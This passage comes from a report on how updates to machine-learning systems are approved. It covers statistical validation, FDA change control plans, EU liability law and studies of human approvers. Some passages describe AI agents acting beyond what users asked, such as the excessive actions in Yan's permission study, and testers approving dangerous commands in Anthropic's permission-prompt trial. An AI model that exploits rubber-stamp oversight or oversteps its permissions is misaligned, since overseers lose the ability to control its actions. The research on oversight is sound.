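4. It calculates an upper limit on the version's true error rate, allowing for chance.
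5. It approves the update only if that limit is at most 4.52% under every condition.

The allowed risk of error shrinks with every proposal. In the experiments, the total allowed risk of ever approving a version above the limit was 0.5%. The method reserved 0.1 percentage points for the standard analysis it used as a reference and divided the other 0.4 among the updates, giving update number *r* a share proportional to 1/*r*². Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum, π²/6, the shares never add up to more than 0.4 points, however many updates arrive. The first update gets about 0.24 percentage points and the tenth about 0.0024. Each later update therefore needs stronger evidence, but the number of simulated datasets required grows slowly.

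In the drug example, an AI model proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. Without validation, the error rate reached 9.8%. Continual validation never approved a version above its limit, and the final versions had 82% of the statistical power (the ability to detect a true yes) that an ideal approver could have achieved. In a second example, about testing new features in a shopping app, the error rate reached 18.3% without validation, and the final versions had 96% of the ideal power with validation.

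One comparison method, particularly relevant to ordinary approval, accepted an update if the new version was demonstrably better at finding true effects. In the shopping example, this led to error rates of up to 81.7%, because an analyst who says yes more often finds more true effects but also raises more false alarms. An approver who checks only whether the new version is better on one measure can therefore approve a very harmful update.

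The guarantee covers only the conditions that the validator simulates. When Sun and colleagues tried the approved drug-analysis versions on 690 other conditions, the error rate was above 5% in 24 of them, though never above 5.8%. The method also requires an unlimited supply of new test cases with known answers. This is possible for many statistical questions but much harder for brain scans, where each new case requires a real patient and a specialist's diagnosis.

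AI agents that rewrite their own instructions and memory raise the same problem of gradual loss. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes requiring each update to improve on the current version in at least one chosen respect and to stay within a margin of a fixed reference version on every ability the owner wants to protect. The owner may replace the reference, but each replacement can permit a further loss. With a two-point margin, five replacements could lower an ability's score by ten points. Lonkar has not tested the proposal on a real agent, and notes that restoring an old version cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as sending a payment.

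### Change control plans for medical devices

American law already allows a version of this approach. The maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a law passed in 2022 lets makers skip this step for changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), provided the device remains safe and effective. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, before any of the changes exist.

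FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, how often, and whether they will be the same on every device.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the results it must achieve.
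- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the current version and keeps this structure. It also covers labelling, quality systems and when a change still needs a new application, according to a summary by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025). The guidance is not binding, and a maker may propose another approach that meets the law.

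Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a group of patients for whom the maker previously lacked data. The 2024 text recommends that a plan contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, so a plan could cover retraining stroke software on more scans but not making it detect tumours as well. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different hospitals.

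The FDA will also consider plans under which software installs updates automatically, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for these updates. An individual update might then take effect without anyone looking at it, and the only human approval would be the one given to the plan at the start.

If a retrained model misses its required results, the maker cannot release it under the plan. A maker that departs from the plan has generally put an illegal product on the market, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. The required results are therefore legally enforceable, unlike a voluntary internal target. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

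The law also partly guards against gradual deterioration. Many devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, not with a later one that may have slowly got worse. But once the FDA clears a later version in a new submission, makers can compare new devices with that version too.

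*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how a maker used a plan to update Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The retrained version had to reach the sensitivity and specificity targets the maker had set for the original device. For subgroups of patients, it had to be non-inferior to the previous version. The fixed targets prevent overall performance from sinking below the original standard, however many updates follow. The subgroup test resembles the Reset policy, so if every later update faced only that comparison, performance for a small group could decline a little each time.

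Few makers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined the AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4%, had a plan. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers to using plans have not been identified. One likely reason is that a plan requires the maker to know in some detail what it will want to change. Another is that a maker needs no plan for changes it judges too minor to require a new submission, which it records in its own files.

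The public can see only part of what the FDA approved. Public documents listed the planned changes for 90% of the plans and described the testing protocol for 83%. For 72%, they covered both of these as well as an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Among devices with a notification plan, 30% relied on contacting users directly and 70% on changes to the labelling or instructions, where a doctor who does not reread them could easily miss an update.

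Other countries may follow the American model. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a document that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published on 6 August 2026. The forum recommends the same three parts and says changes should stay within the software's original purpose. It expects most revisions of a plan to need a new authorisation, though some countries may allow minor revisions without one. It also warns that the first review will become more complex, because regulators have to judge the product and its future changes together.

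### Changes fixed in advance under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar effect, because a change that the maker planned in the original assessment does not count as a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, the maker must have decided on the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. If a hospital's diagnostic system retrains every month as the documentation describes, it needs no new assessment.

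The Act does not specify how detailed the description must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. "The model will be retrained on new patient data" might be enough, or the maker might have to name the data, the tests and the largest acceptable loss. The EU's medical device law has no directly equivalent concept, so a maker may have to assess the same update under two definitions. Until regulators or courts settle the matter, the FDA's guidance is the most developed model for writing such a plan.

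These rules do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need outside assessment under other EU laws, including many medical devices. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will fall under the requirements only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining that changes a network's weights but not its layout would count as a significant design change, and a maker could avoid the question by not updating an old model.

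### Who is competent to set the thresholds

Under a change control plan, people approve the measures, the margins and the testing procedure, and the test results then determine which versions are released. Approvers don't need to inspect the change itself, because they can read a threshold and work out what it allows. The plan also replaces many rushed approvals with one decision that deserves careful attention. But the person who makes that decision has to understand what the numbers will mean for patients.

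In the stroke example, the update missed 40 more blockages and raised 360 fewer false alarms. Approving a five-point margin means accepting that trade, which avoids nine false alarms for each extra blockage missed. A neurologist can judge whether the trade is worthwhile without knowing anything about neural networks. The answer also depends on where the hospital uses the software, because a margin that makes sense in a general screening programme could be reckless in a specialist stroke unit, where blockages are more common. If only 100 of 10,000 scans showed a blockage, the same update would miss four more blockages and avoid 396 false alarms, or 99 for each extra blockage missed.

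A statistician is better placed to judge whether the tests can detect the losses the neurologist wants to rule out. Narrowing the margin from five points to one requires 25 times as many patients, so the earlier example would need more than 6,000 instead of 250. The statistician should also ask which earlier versions each update has to match and how many attempts the maker gets. Someone who knows the patients has to choose which groups to measure separately.

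The maker knows the most about the model and the planned changes, but it also gains from wide margins and a broad list of permitted updates. Feng and colleagues expect companies to "cast as wide a net as possible" in these lists. The FDA can employ specialists to challenge the lists. Under the AI Act, makers assess their own systems for most of the uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring. A lender that builds its own credit model could then write the plan, set the margins and decide that both are adequate, with no outside check before use.

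A plant engineer could set some thresholds well, such as the highest feed rate the cooling can handle, but would probably need help to judge whether a supplier's trial was large enough. A homeowner could not set the thresholds or judge the trial, so for household products the practical choice is between thresholds the maker picks alone and ones a competent outside body has reviewed.

Even well-chosen thresholds become outdated as patients, treatments and equipment change. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest that human experts review the model thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. The experts could compare the current model with the first one on recent patients, test it on groups that earlier tests left out, and check whether the original margins still make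 sense.

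## The case for relying on accountable experts and makers

Legally requiring homeowners to approve an update does not give them the skill to judge it. The law could instead give the duty to judge to people who can test the update and will have to pay if it causes harm. The maker of a smart lock would have this duty, as would the maker of a diagnostic tool, perhaps along with the hospital's own specialists.

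The argument depends on makers having both the ability and the incentive to test an update. The maker of a face-recognition lock can try a retrained network on thousands of faces in dim light. An owner has good reason to want that test but cannot run it, and may discover a fault only when the door stays shut. But a maker that loses nothing when owners are locked out may not bother to run the test.

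This approach mainly addresses the approver's lack of expertise, since the maker's experts cannot read the weights either.

### What happens when rules depend on an overseer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared 41 policies with research on how well people oversee algorithms. Twenty of the policies restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

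Green found weaknesses in all three approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official sign whatever the algorithm proposes. Discretion helps only if officials overrule the algorithm at the right times, and most of the research suggested they do not. None of the policies that called for meaningful input defined it precisely.

Green also argues that these policies make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. Detroit police, for example, wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system blamed its operators. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the detective who relied on it.

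Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. An agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency would test the oversight in experiments, ideally with lay people first and then with the officials who will do the job. The public or an elected body must then approve the report before the agency can use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the council's approval.

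Green was writing about officials who oversee individual decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, but the same burden of proof could apply to updates. A chemical company that lists its engineer's signature as a safeguard against bad updates would have to show that its engineers can catch them, perhaps by including some deliberately faulty versions in a test. If the engineers approved most of the faulty versions, the company could not count the signature as protection.

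Green wants institutions to prove their case to the public and rejects letting algorithms run without human oversight, so this is not an argument for simply trusting makers. For a frequently updated product, a public body would probably have to approve the testing procedure, because approving every retraining would be impractical.

### Blame without control

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people can blame the nearest human operator of an automated system for an accident over which the operator had limited control. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system's reputation.

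One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters, one of which clogged that morning. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

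Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects that they got most of the blame while the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped their choices got little. A few famous accidents show that this can happen but not how often it does.

An engineer who signs the approval form for a retrained controller is in a similar position. If the controller later damages the plant, investigators will find the engineer's name on the form but may find no record of the supplier's decision not to test a rare combination of readings. The signature makes the engineer easy to blame, even though the supplier had more control over the fault.

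### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight that are often wrong. The assumptions are about people who monitor a system's decisions as it makes them, but each could also be wrong when someone approves an update. The invented examples in the right-hand column illustrate how.

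| Mistaken assumption | How it could fail for an update |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the expected conditions | The maker tested the new version only on dry roads |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | The new version is confidently wrong, so it alerts nobody |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | A message reading "all tests passed" persuades the approver before they see the results |
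| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Software selects the new version, and the manager always agrees |
| The overseer has the authority to decide | An engineer expects trouble for delaying production |
| People and machines together work better | The engineer and the testing software each miss faults that the other was meant to catch |
| The overseer has the means to intervene | Nobody kept the old version, so the approver cannot restore it |
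| Explanations improve oversight | A clear summary omits the rare cases that changed |
| Oversight makes up for a system's shortcomings | The maker tests less because the hospital will check |
| The overseer knows what to do | Nobody has told the approver what would justify a refusal |
| The overseer is able to do the task | The approver has ten minutes to read forty pages of results |
| The overseer has fitting intentions | The manager's target is the number of updates released |

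Several of these failed together in Poland's public employment service. From 2014 to 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were officially allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

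An overseer can also be at fault. The safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was watching a television show on a phone, according to EDPS. American accident investigators also faulted Uber because its system did too little to ensure that the driver paid attention. Elish, discussing the same crash, notes that the driver faced possible criminal charges. The driver's negligence does not excuse a company that relied on constant attention as its main safeguard.

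Organisations could give approvers more time, training and authority, as the EDPS recommends for overseers. That could help a plant engineer considerably, but no realistic amount of training would prepare every homeowner to judge a lock's retrained model.

Some financial regulators have also questioned how much a human in the loop achieves. In May 2026, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than having a human in the loop. On this view, a bank should answer for a faulty update to its credit model whether or not an employee approved it.

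### How a novice can choose whom to trust

An approver who relies on experts still has a decision to make, because experts can be wrong, biased or in disagreement. The approver can judge either the issue itself or the people who claim to know about it. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, which criticizes the second approach, accepts that the first is extremely unpromising for a novice.

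The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed the second approach. His *Experts* (2001) identifies five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts. The Australian Parliamentary Library's *Expertise and public policy* suggests very similar questions for policy makers. The table applies Goldman's five kinds of evidence to a maker's claim that an update is safe.

| Evidence | What it could be for an update | Can an ordinary approver check it? |
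|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The maker's test report and its replies to critics | Partly, if there is a public dispute |
| Agreement among experts | Other laboratories also find the update safe | They can count the laboratories, but may not know whether each ran its own tests |
| Appraisals by other experts | A regulator has certified the maker's procedures | Usually, but the certificate may not cover this update |
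| Interests and biases | The maker profits from the release, or pays the laboratory | Often |
| Track record | How the maker's earlier updates turned out | Only if someone records and publishes the failures |

A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's technical claims are true, but may be able to see which of two experts answers criticism better. Suppose a researcher reports that an updated lock fails in dim light. The maker publishes 5,000 trials in dim light, and the researcher has no answer to them. An owner who cannot assess the trials still has some reason to side with the maker. Goldman warns that a smooth reply may reflect skill at debating more than knowledge. For most updates, nobody outside the company has examined the new version, so owners have no debate to judge.

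Agreement among experts counts for more when they reach their conclusions separately. Let *X* be the first expert's verdict that an update is safe and *Y* the second expert's. Goldman's analysis measures how strongly the two verdicts together support the claim by multiplying two ratios:

- P(*X* | safe) / P(*X* | harmful)
- P(*Y* | *X* and safe) / P(*Y* | *X* and harmful)

Suppose one update in 20 is harmful, so the odds that an update is safe are 19 to 1. A laboratory passes 90% of safe updates and 30% of harmful ones. Its approval triples the odds to 57 to 1, so one approved update in 58 is harmful. A second laboratory has the same error rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first laboratory's. If it also approves the update, the odds rise to 171 to 1, or one harmful update in 172.

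Suppose the second laboratory only reads the first one's report and endorses 95% of both the safe and the unsafe updates that the first passed. The second ratio is then 1, and the risk stays at one in 58. Ten such endorsements would not lower it either. An approver should therefore ask whether the supporting experts ran their own tests and used their own data.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that a novice often should not simply side with the larger number of experts, but disputes the general principle behind Goldman's argument. One possible exception is an endorser who runs no tests but is good at choosing which laboratories to trust. A novice could learn something about the laboratory from that endorsement, though the endorser would be no better at spotting the laboratory's occasional mistakes.

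Appraisals by other experts include degrees, accreditations and official certificates. A homeowner can look for a certificate much more easily than they can judge a test report. But a certificate for a maker's update procedures, such as the one carmakers need under the UN rules, is evidence about the procedures in general, and the new version could still contain a fault that those procedures failed to catch.

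An expert's interests are often easier to discover than their technical competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gap is a good reason to give less weight to a maker's favourable report than to an equally careful one from a laboratory with nothing to gain. It doesn't prove that the companies distorted their results, since they may have funded only studies they expected to go well.

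Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because some expert claims become easy to check later. Most people cannot predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, people who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair.

A retrained model has no record of its own, but the team that tested it may have one, and the useful record is how often the maker's assurances have proved correct. An owner can easily check whether an update stopped a lock from freezing, as the maker promised. Checking that the update did no harm is much harder, because each owner sees only one lock. Even if none of a maker's last 20 updates was harmful, the true rate of harmful updates could be as high as one in seven, at the 95% confidence level. An outside body that collected fault reports from all owners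 and published them by version would give novices a much better record to judge.

### Who pays when an update causes harm

European law will soon hold makers more clearly liable for their updates. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It gives people a right to compensation for certain harm from a defective product without having to prove that the maker was careless. The Directive counts software as a product, and one of its recitals extends this to software in the cloud and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

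Under the rules, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account how any ability to go on learning affects the product. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from any of the following within its control:

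- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of the updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification

A maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through another company. So a lock maker could not avoid liability by arguing that the lock worked when it left the factory and became unsafe only after retraining.

Approval by the user has little effect on these rights. The maker cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, so a prompt reading "I accept all risks of this update" would not protect it. Its liability to that person is also not reduced because a third party contributed to the harm. If a hospital approves a faulty diagnostic update and a patient is injured, the patient can still claim full compensation from the maker, although the maker may be able to recover some of it from others. A hospital that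 retrains the system itself, outside the maker's control, could count as a manufacturer if the change is substantial.

The rules on evidence help people who cannot explain what changed inside a model. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test records. If the maker does not disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely. The maker may rebut these presumptions.

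Under the Directive, a maker is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the product. This defence could matter a great deal for unreadable updates. A carmaker might argue that no expert could have found a braking fault by reading the weights. The injured cyclist could answer that an ordinary test at dusk would have revealed it. The cyclist has the better argument, because the defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect by any method, including testing. The defence would be more plausible for a fault that appeared only under an extremely unusual combination of conditions.

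The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. It does not cover damage to property used only for work, such as a reactor, but it would cover a worker whom the reactor injured. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that it also excludes financial loss without any such damage. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a retrained credit model would need another legal basis for a claim. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

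The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules, and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

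It is less clear how the new Directive will treat devices sold before 9 December 2026 and retrained afterwards. The device itself predates the rules, but a claimant might argue that the new software is a separate product that reached the market later.

### Makers as judges of their own work

A maker that tests its own update also profits from releasing it. Defenders of this approach can answer that liability makes the maker bear some of the users' losses. Suppose an update has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would cause €40 million of harm, and a €1 million test would reveal it. The test prevents €2 million of harm on average, so a maker that expects to pay for all the harm will save money by running it.

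But if victims recover only 40% of their losses, the test saves the maker €800,000 on average, so the maker has a financial reason to skip it. Victims may never connect an injury with an update, or may suffer losses that the law does not cover. A small company with only €5 million to lose has an even weaker incentive to test.

Separating roles inside the company can help. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital policy department, DG CNECT, explains the EU's code for makers of general-purpose AI models. Under the code, providers must say who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Someone providing assurance is more likely to object to a bad update if they do not report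 to the person who wants to release the model. Both still work for the same company, so high-risk updates also need outside testers who can publish an unfavourable result.

### Compensation comes too late

Liability can influence a maker's decision before release, but compensation comes only after someone has been harmed. Money cannot restore a life, and a court case may take years. Injured people generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The delay and the risk of irreversible harm are good reasons to combine liability with testing before release, especially for cars and medical devices. The delay matters much less for a film recommender, whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

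### Keeping the right to refuse

Users may lose the chance to refuse updates if the law no longer asks for their approval, but the law can make the maker responsible for judging whether an update is safe and still let the owner decline it. Owners may prefer the version they have, which already justifies a right to refuse updates to companion chatbots. The Product Liability Directive partly supports this division, because owners who accept an update do not waive their right to compensation. Refusing may be riskier, because a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, and a maker might argue that an owner was at fault for declining a safety update.

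By refusing an update, a plant engineer can also tell the supplier something it may not know, such as that the cooling water gets too warm in August. Removing the engineer's approval would lose that knowledge, but making the engineer answer for the whole update would mean blaming them for faults that only the supplier could have found. The engineer could instead approve the operating limits on the change form, and the supplier could sign for the network's tested performance within them.

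## Whether people who confirm changes catch the bad ones

Very few studies have measured how often people recognise and refuse a harmful update to a learned model. Most of the evidence comes from people approving a machine's outputs, such as diagnoses or code, or its actions, such as commands to delete files. In those tasks people can at least read what they are approving.

### Experiments with updates

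*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports the closest test of whether people catch bad updates. The researchers asked 280 people online to help train a program that moves around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected some of the program's moves, and the researchers then offered the pre-trained version that best matched those corrections. They warned participants that an update could make the program worse. Most participants watched the old and new versions play side by side and then accepted or refused the new one.

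How well people caught harmful updates depended on which board they watched. One group watched both versions play the board on which they had just made their corrections. When the new version was worse on average across 18 boards, this group refused it only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Another group watched the board on which the two versions' scores differed most, and refused 72.7% of the harmful updates. The first group could see whether their corrections had worked on that one board, but not how the update had changed play on the others. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen.

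The better result is hard to reproduce in a real product. The researchers could find the revealing board because they had a complete scoring rule and could run both versions on any board. With that information, they could have rejected the harmful updates without asking anyone. The participants were also not experts, and the test environment, a grid with lava, was far simpler than a hospital.

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people notice that a model has changed. In the experiment, 252 people searched for matches to American Civil War portraits, using one of two versions of a face recognition model. After each search, they said whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They were right 48.87% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it had not.

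The older version returned 378 possible matches on average and the newer one only 20. But the portrait usually changed between searches too, so participants could easily mistake the effect of a different model for the effect of a different face. Users of real products have the same difficulty, because they rarely give a new version exactly the same task as the old one. A right to return to the old version after a trial therefore helps with changes people can feel, as with Replika, but protects them much less against a subtle loss of accuracy.

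People also struggle with updates they can read. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied edits to an AI agent's skills, which are stored instructions and code. Eighteen graduate students in software engineering made 1,080 judgements about whether an edit had broken something that used to work. About half the edits were harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Students who saw only the edit were right 54.8% of the time. When they also saw the results of tests built from the skill's past behaviour, their accuracy rose to 84.6%, and the median time per judgement fell from 95 to 61 seconds.

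The automatic procedure that used these tests made the right decision on about 90% of the full set of edits from which the students' cases came. The students therefore probably did no better than if they had followed its decisions. This counts against the idea that approvers would catch most bad updates if they could read them. Engineers who had maintained the skills for years might do better than students who spent a minute and a half on each edit.

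Companies often compare two versions of a web page by showing each to some of their visitors. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that more than 200 web professionals competed for prize money by predicting the winners of eight such comparisons, and on average did no better than chance. They could see both versions, but which one won depended on how thousands of visitors would react.

### Permission prompts

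The largest trial concerns approval of actions rather than model updates. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accept 97% of these prompts. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also accept 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless.

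The trial gives better evidence of how well people check. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

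The testers had no work of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at their jobs. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands or report how often testers refused harmless ones.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the trial while announcing that an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, would replace most permission prompts by default. It also told customers that developers who use the check produce about 25% more proposed code changes. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic's Cat Wu said before the figures came out that the main risks with the check were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The count of refusals is simple and hard to distort, but a company without a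 commercial interest might have designed a different test.

The published counts also show that a person would have added little to the automated check. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A manager who signs an update after it has passed its tests may add just as little, unless they look for something the tests do not cover.

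Code reviewers seem to become more lenient over months as well as within a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of the reviewers' records to 36.8% in the later half. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

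This could mean that reviewers stopped looking as closely, or that the agents' code improved, since developers updated the agents during the study. The drop in comments fits both explanations. Even at the end, reviewers approved well under half of the changes outright. People may check more carefully when they review a whole piece of work than when a prompt interrupts their own work.

### Why people stop reading

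In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about handling requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The interviewees gave several reasons:

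- **Familiarity:** After many similar requests, one developer "stopped caring".
- **Volume:** Some agents make more requests than a person can read.
- **Lost time:** An agent is supposed to save work, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".
- **Deadlines:** One described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of the code, only testing it afterwards.
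- **Other protection:** Some worked in an isolated environment where a mistake could do little damage.

The last reason is sensible, and so is much of the skimming. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Saving attention for requests that look risky fails for a retrained model, because a harmful update usually arrives with the same prompt and positive release notes as a harmless one.

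People may also overestimate how careful they are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. That seems inconsistent with a catch rate of 13.6%, although the testers were different people doing a different task. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers did not observe them at work. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should not treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want, because it may only reflect fatigue. For the same reason, years of accepted updates may not show that a device maker's customers are content.

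### Automation bias among experts

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without adequate checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of it in aviation and AI-assisted medical diagnosis. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. An approver makes an error of commission by accepting a misleading test result, and an error of omission by not asking about a group of patients that the test report leaves out.

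*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often pathology experts dropped a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice. The experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI, they changed their answer to match the AI's. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. These harmful changes were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

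The 7% is a low estimate of how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Even so, the experts usually kept to their own view when the AI disagreed, and they had formed that view by looking at the sample before they saw the advice. Someone approving an update often has no sample to look at and no opinion of their own to compare with the maker's.

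### What improves checking

In 1996 Mosier and colleagues reported on students and airline pilots who flew simulated flights with automated aids. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. People who feel accountable may be more careful anyway, so this does not prove that a rule making people accountable would have the same effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability.

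A pilot can check an automated reading against other instruments, but an approver who feels accountable for an unreadable update can only examine the test report more closely or ask for another test. Feeling accountable is therefore useful for a release manager who can order more tests, but nearly useless for a homeowner who can't. Accountability can also encourage needless refusals if approvers expect blame for a bad update but none for delaying a good one.

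According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it. Nobody can form an independent opinion of a set of weights, but an expert can form one about particular cases. The plant engineer could write down an acceptable feed rate for 20 difficult situations before looking at what the retrained network proposes, then ask the supplier about each disagreement. This covers only the situations the engineer thinks of, and it takes an hour or two, so it suits a yearly update much better than a daily one.

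Approvers can be asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code, for example, sometimes presents a whole plan for approval. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People clearly engage more with plans, but many rejections may just mean the user wanted something else.

Reducing the number of prompts does not always help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared ways for people without a software background to supervise an agent. In a simulated day, the agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action. Others wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for matters such as spending money or deleting things.

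The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among participants who used them. These participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and they usually approved the actions when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The two designs differed in several ways, so the lower number of prompts may not explain the worse result. Approving one update a year instead of 50 would likewise improve checking only if someone used the extra time for tests.

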